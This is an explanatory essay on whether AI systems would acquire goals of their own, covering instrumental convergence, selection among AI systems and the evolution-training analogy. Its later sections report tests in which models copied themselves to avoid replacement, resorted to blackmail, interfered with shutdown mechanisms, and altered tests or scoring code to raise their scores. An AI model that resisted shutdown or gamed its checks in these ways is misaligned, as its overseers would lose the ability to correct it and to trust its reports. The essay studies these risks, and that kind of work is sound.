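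It is not yet known whether notes and longer contexts are enough for a model to learn during use, or whether its weights must change. Astra's scores show that a model can get through a short game by retaining its earlier reasoning, but learning a job may take years. ARC-AGI-3 also does not establish that machines learn as efficiently as people overall, because its score counts actions within a game and leaves out the trillions of words a model was trained on beforehand.

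## Whether machines would acquire goals of their own

Animals avoid death and compete for food because ancestors that did so left more descendants. AI systems have no such ancestors, so they might become far more capable than people without resisting shutdown. Some researchers expect them to resist anyway, because they think competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection. Others expect resistance because they think a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, or that training tends to produce goals its designers did not choose. A goal here means an outcome that a system reliably works towards, whether or not it feels anything.

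### Intelligence without a survival instinct

Anthony Zador, who proposed the genomic bottleneck, and Yann LeCun, then an AI researcher at Facebook, argued in 2019 that fears of a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their article in Scientific American, traces this confusion to human ancestry, because intelligence helped primates win rank and mates. In their view, intelligence is only a means to a goal and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. For example, female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, presumably no cleverer, fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems can serve whatever goals people set, because these systems did not go through natural selection.

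The elephants are good evidence about dominance but not about survival, because elephants of both sexes avoid death. Existing machines are better evidence about survival. Deep Blue played chess at the highest level and did nothing to stop IBM from retiring it, but it could not represent its own shutdown or plan to prevent it. It is therefore weak evidence about machines that can do both.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection in an online argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee, near a person who might switch it off. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch off the robot first. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses a button that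 disables the person. A robot that maximises expected reward will press the button even if it has no survival instinct, and it would still do so if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a foolish designer would leave out safeguards. A penalty of 0.5 for disabling the person would solve the problem in this example, because pressing the button would then be worth only 0.5. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes. Russell replied that companies often give machines the wrong objective. As LeCun had mentioned, Facebook had maximised clicks and later stopped.

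Zador doubted that harming people would often be the best plan, since they would retaliate. A robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The penalty in the example does not rule out that outcome, because it covers disabling the person but not locking the door.

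Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can make a machine's objectives match what they want, and how sure they need to be. He suggested that Zador and LeCun might accept a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not take that risk with human survival. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, argues that both sides missed the main issue, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan for a machine, or that a machine learns to seek power, given what we know about its objective and surroundings.

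### Survival as a means to other goals

Russell's robot is a special case of an older argument. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture given the year before, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot is capable enough to foresee the effects of its actions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent this.
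2. More computers, energy and time would help it to play more and better chess, so it will try to acquire them.
3. Better algorithms would improve its play from then on, so it will try to improve itself.
4. A robot with a different goal would play less chess, so it will protect its present goal from change.

The chess robot is only an example. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies the same reasoning to companies, committees and bacteria, and states that the reasoning is not restricted to evolved systems. Philosophers call the claim instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on similar means. Omohundro's word "drives" can mislead, since the robot has nothing like a fear of death and would destroy itself if that led to more chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines the drives as tendencies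 that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. LeCun could accept that definition, because he expects designers to counteract the drives.

The argument assumes that capable machines will pursue their goals consistently. Omohundro supports this with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will pay to travel in circles, and others can profit by selling the tickets. Rivals in markets and in nature exploit such weaknesses, so competition tends to remove them. Omohundro thinks that a machine able to examine its own design would also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes a consistent agent but is sceptical of arguments that every highly optimised agent must be consistent.

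Several researchers have tried to calculate how many possible goals would give a machine a reason to stay on. Imagine a case in which shutdown leads to one outcome, while a machine that stays on can choose between three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the best choice for three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on led to only one outcome, the share would fall to a half, because staying on helps only by giving the machine a choice later. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021.

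The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he argues that if an agent's desires are random, we should not give better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its own survival or bring it more resources. Such an agent may just as easily prefer a world without itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, however, he does find that the agent's choices are biased towards preserving its present desires and towards leaving less to chance.

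Tarsney partly defends the older claim. He finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that knowing this is often not enough to predict what an agent will do. For example, if one option lets it bring about A or B and another lets it bring about C or D, we cannot say which it will choose without knowing what it wants. The choice is easier to predict if one option offers nearly absolute power, because that option includes most of what the others offer. The argument therefore applies better to an extremely capable machine than to an office assistant.

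An agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that machines would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows this.

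In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the simpler comparison that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources. She is right, but the person has other goals that rule this out, and could not do it anyway. So the example supports Thorstad's point about competing goals more than it undermines the claim that power is useful. Whether a machine would show similar restraint depends on what else it has learned to value, which instrumental convergence does not determine.

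### Agents that cannot reproduce

Daeyeol Lee sees brains as agents that evolved to solve problems for their genes, the principals, and he sees AI as solving problems for people in a similar way. The Next Web quotes his view that today's AI lacks true intelligence because people chose the problems it solves. He does not see machines outperforming people as a threat, since a machine that could not do so would be useless. He expects people to "remain the principal" as long as computers do not physically reproduce themselves, much as a brain that cannot copy itself continues to work for its genes.

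It is sensible to watch for machines that can reproduce, because a machine that depends on people for chips and electricity will stop working if they stop supplying them. But in Lee's own model, even a dependent agent can act against its principal whenever its reward measures the wrong thing, as sales at a loss and contraception both show. Selection can correct such brains over many generations, while people may get few chances to correct a powerful machine.

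The word "physically" also makes the threshold look higher than it is. A trained model is a file, and a computer can copy it without building another computer. Biological viruses reproduce using the machinery of other organisms' cells. A program that could obtain computing time by itself could reproduce in the same way, long before robots could run chip factories.

### Competition between AI systems

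Selection could also act on AI systems while people are still copying them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many systems that differ from one another. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs or imitate competitors. Customers adopt some systems more widely than others. Web browsers developed similarly. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

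Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an organism's own information at the expense of others. He gives the example of male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner. AI systems would not need a wish to spread for selection to favour such behaviour, just as lions need no malice to kill cubs. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because a less careful one may take its customers. The change might also be fast, because AI generations could be very short.

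The outcome depends on how often people catch the second, less scrupulous agent. Suppose it starts with 10% of the market and would spread 5% faster than the first in each round of adoption. Without any checks, it would have about 56% of the market after 50 rounds. If testers, customers or courts removed a tenth of its copies in every round, its share would fall below 1%. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so meeting them does not determine whether selfishness will spread. The two agents would spread equally fast if people removed about 4.8% of the second agent's copies in each round.

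The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a general form of this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Clearly Darwinian processes involve accurate copying, mostly small changes and inheritance from a few parents. AI development differs in most of these ways. Engineers make large changes on purpose, and companies borrow from competitors as well as from their own earlier products, so lines of descent mix.

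Boudry and Friederich argue that who does the selecting matters most. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but many breeders have selected for obedience and against aggression towards people. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard current AI systems are domesticated because developers choose which ones to build and release. Domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing. But the result depends on what the breeders want, and hardly any buyer wants a machine that pursues its own survival against its owner's instructions.

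They answer the point about ruthless competition with examples from other industries. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and regulators investigate accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

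A crash or a meltdown is hard to hide, which gives both industries an advantage that AI developers may lack. Hendrycks lists being useful and only appearing useful as separate traits that could help a product spread. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are unusually opaque and have so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger, but they reply that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding genes. This shows that people can select well among things they do not understand. However, those farmers could usually see the traits they cared about, and they still sometimes bred poisonous potatoes.

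Boudry and Friederich argue that a system must already be selfish to hide selfish aims and pass the tests, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to anyone who says selection starts with scheming machines, but selection can favour harmful behaviour without scheming. If some systems happen to behave worse in situations that nobody tests, developers will keep copying them, and any commercial benefit of that behaviour will help them spread.

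Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, in one case, selection could produce machines that seek dominance and resist shutdown. This could happen if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would still not be blind. In a later summary, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry writes that Hendrycks's paper persuaded him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about evolution but remained worried about other routes to disaster.

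Boudry also notes that thousands of years of domestication have not removed the instincts cattle inherited from their wild ancestors, so they still struggle if they sense danger at slaughter. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from text written by humans, who inherited such instincts from theirs.

### The analogy between evolution and training

Evolution can illustrate how training goes wrong. It selected for reproductive success but produced people who like sweet drinks and use contraception. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this history to describe a possible problem in machine learning. Training may produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that objective may differ from the one the training rewarded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their book *If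 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody who knew only that evolution rewarded reproduction could have predicted ice cream or artificial sweeteners, and that developers similarly cannot predict what a trained superintelligence would want.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that training a neural network resembles learning within a human lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Evolution selected genomes, which specify learning rules and built-in rewards, and each brain then acquired its values by learning. A brain may learn for nearly a billion seconds between one human generation and the next, but almost none of what it learns passes to the genes. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will be used.

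| | Evolution | Training a model | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process scores | Reproductive success | Prediction errors, then rewards and ratings | Partly, as both score results rather than motives |
| What it changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The weights that produce the behaviour | No |
| How detailed the feedback is | Roughly one result per lifetime, mixed with luck | A separate adjustment to each weight, many times over | No |
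| Whether the score fixes the goal | No, since a taste for sweetness also helped people reproduce | No, since different goals can earn the same reward | Yes |
| Whether the learner could understand the target | No ancestor had the concept of fitness | A language model can describe what its developers want | No |
| What happens in new conditions | Old goals can lead away from fitness | Learned goals can lead away from what developers want | Yes |
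| How mistakes are corrected | Selection over many generations | Testing and further training | Partly, as developers can correct only what they detect |

Pope's objection removes one explanation for unintended goals, the narrow channel through the genome, but experiments have produced such goals without that channel. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained directly to open chests with keys. If each key opens one chest, an agent that picks up every key on a level with two keys and ten chests will open as many chests as possible, so training cannot distinguish a goal of collecting keys from a goal of opening chests. The difference matters on a level with ten keys and two chests. The trained agent went on collecting keys and ignored chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful. When researchers moved the agent elsewhere, it destroyed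 the forest there.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A different fault, reward mis-specification, occurs when the reward itself is wrong. One agent was supposed to water tomatoes, but its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned reward for raising the top of the red block, so it stood the red block on end instead.

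Pope's argument about ice cream depends on the distinction between these faults. A hunter-gatherer who had never tasted ice cream did not want it, while a modern child eats some, enjoys it and learns to want more. Pope regards them as two learners with different experiences, not as one learner carrying an old goal into a new setting. On this view, the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding behaviour they do not want. This is a good objection to calling the taste for ice cream misgeneralisation, but a reward chosen in advance may still favour things its designer never imagined, as the tomato reward did.

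Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from examples in simple games, because advanced systems understand far more about people. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer makes the crudest stories about machines that take instructions too literally less plausible. But it is weak evidence of how a model would behave, because training can teach a model to describe the right action without making it reliably take that action when a reward depends on something else.

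LeCun argued in 2019 that machines should be easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education influence people only indirectly. Engineers can change a reward and retrain a network, which evolution could never do quickly. But no single line of code states a modern network's goal. As Thorstad acknowledges, even current systems are hard to interpret, so developers may not know what needs correcting.

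The analogy therefore shows that a reward does not determine the goal a learner acquires. It does not show how far the goal will differ from the reward, because no one was checking the results of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to show that the difference will be large and fatal.

### Self-preservation in tests

In a lecture in July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that such systems want to survive. Quanta Magazine checked the story against transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve a particular goal at all costs, then let it discover that its replacement would not pursue that goal. Hinton replied that he had relied on a document from Anthropic. He added that any sufficiently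 intelligent system able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

The instructions are evidence against a survival instinct, but they are consistent with Omohundro's argument. A system that protects itself because it has been told to finish a task at all costs is treating survival as a means of finishing the task, as he predicted. The test cannot show how often systems would protect themselves under ordinary instructions.

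Other test results were less encouraging. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where a company planned to replace them, in some cases even when the replacement would have had the same goal. Palisade Research reported the same year that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. How often they did this depended heavily on how clear the instructions were and how much the wording suggested a threat to the model's survival.

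These results do not show that the models fear death, and similar behaviour could have several causes.

| Cause | How the behaviour arises | When we should expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved drive | Ancestors that protected themselves left more copies | In most situations, whatever the current task |
| Imitation of text | People and fictional machines resist death in the training text | When a situation resembles such stories |
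| Learning from reward | Working around obstacles earned higher scores in training | When an obstacle stands between the system and a score |
| Planning | Staying on helps to achieve some other goal | Only while it helps to achieve that goal |

The models' sensitivity to wording fits imitation best, since a dramatic description of shutdown resembles fiction more than a dull one does. Their interference with shutdown during a task also fits learning from reward, because training had rewarded them for completing tasks. The test results can be explained without an evolved drive, and developers had not put the models through a contest in which self-protection led to more copies. But the causes are hard to separate, because the same model may have learned from both stories and rewards, and may also plan.

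Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, sets a much stricter condition for really caring about survival. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine would need a body whose parts depend on one another and break down unless the machine maintains them, as a cell must keep repairing itself. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because nothing it writes maintains or damages the network that wrote it. Di Paolo thinks Hinton has the order wrong, because an organism cares first about existing and only then about particular tasks. This is a reasonable account of what survival means to a living thing, but a machine with no concern for itself could still disable its off switch to finish a task.

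### The pursuit of scores

The evidence that AI systems pursue scores in unintended ways is stronger. Omohundro foresaw a version of this in his example of a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal were to maximize that count, it could change the number and stop playing. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of events in the world. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because a program or a person has to turn those events into a number before the network can learn from them. The agent with the bucket over its head exploited that step.

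More capable systems have done similar things. METR (2025) reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading models sometimes raised their scores on programming and research tasks by changing the tests or scoring code instead of doing the work. When METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, whether its users wanted this, it answered no.

This behaviour raised the models' scores but did nothing for their survival. It resembles an animal seeking sweetness more than one fleeing a predator. The results come from tests, so they do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use. Still, the model cheated even though it could recognise that its users did not want this. That weakens Thorstad's argument that advanced systems are less likely to exploit a badly specified goal because they understand what people want.

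How developers can prevent a model from resisting shutdown depends on why it resists. If it is imitating fiction, they can change its training text or teach it a different role. If it learned to value scores, they have to find the rewards that taught it to. If it protects itself as part of a plan, it needs other goals that outweigh the plan, such as obeying the person who can shut it down. Mitchell, who rejects the idea that current systems want to survive, warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

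A learned habit could also become an evolved one. Hendrycks expects that AI systems may eventually design their successors and create the data to train them. A habit of avoiding shutdown, first learned from human stories, could then pass from one generation of systems to the next. If systems with the habit stayed in use longer and produced more of the training data, selection would favour it even if no person chose it.
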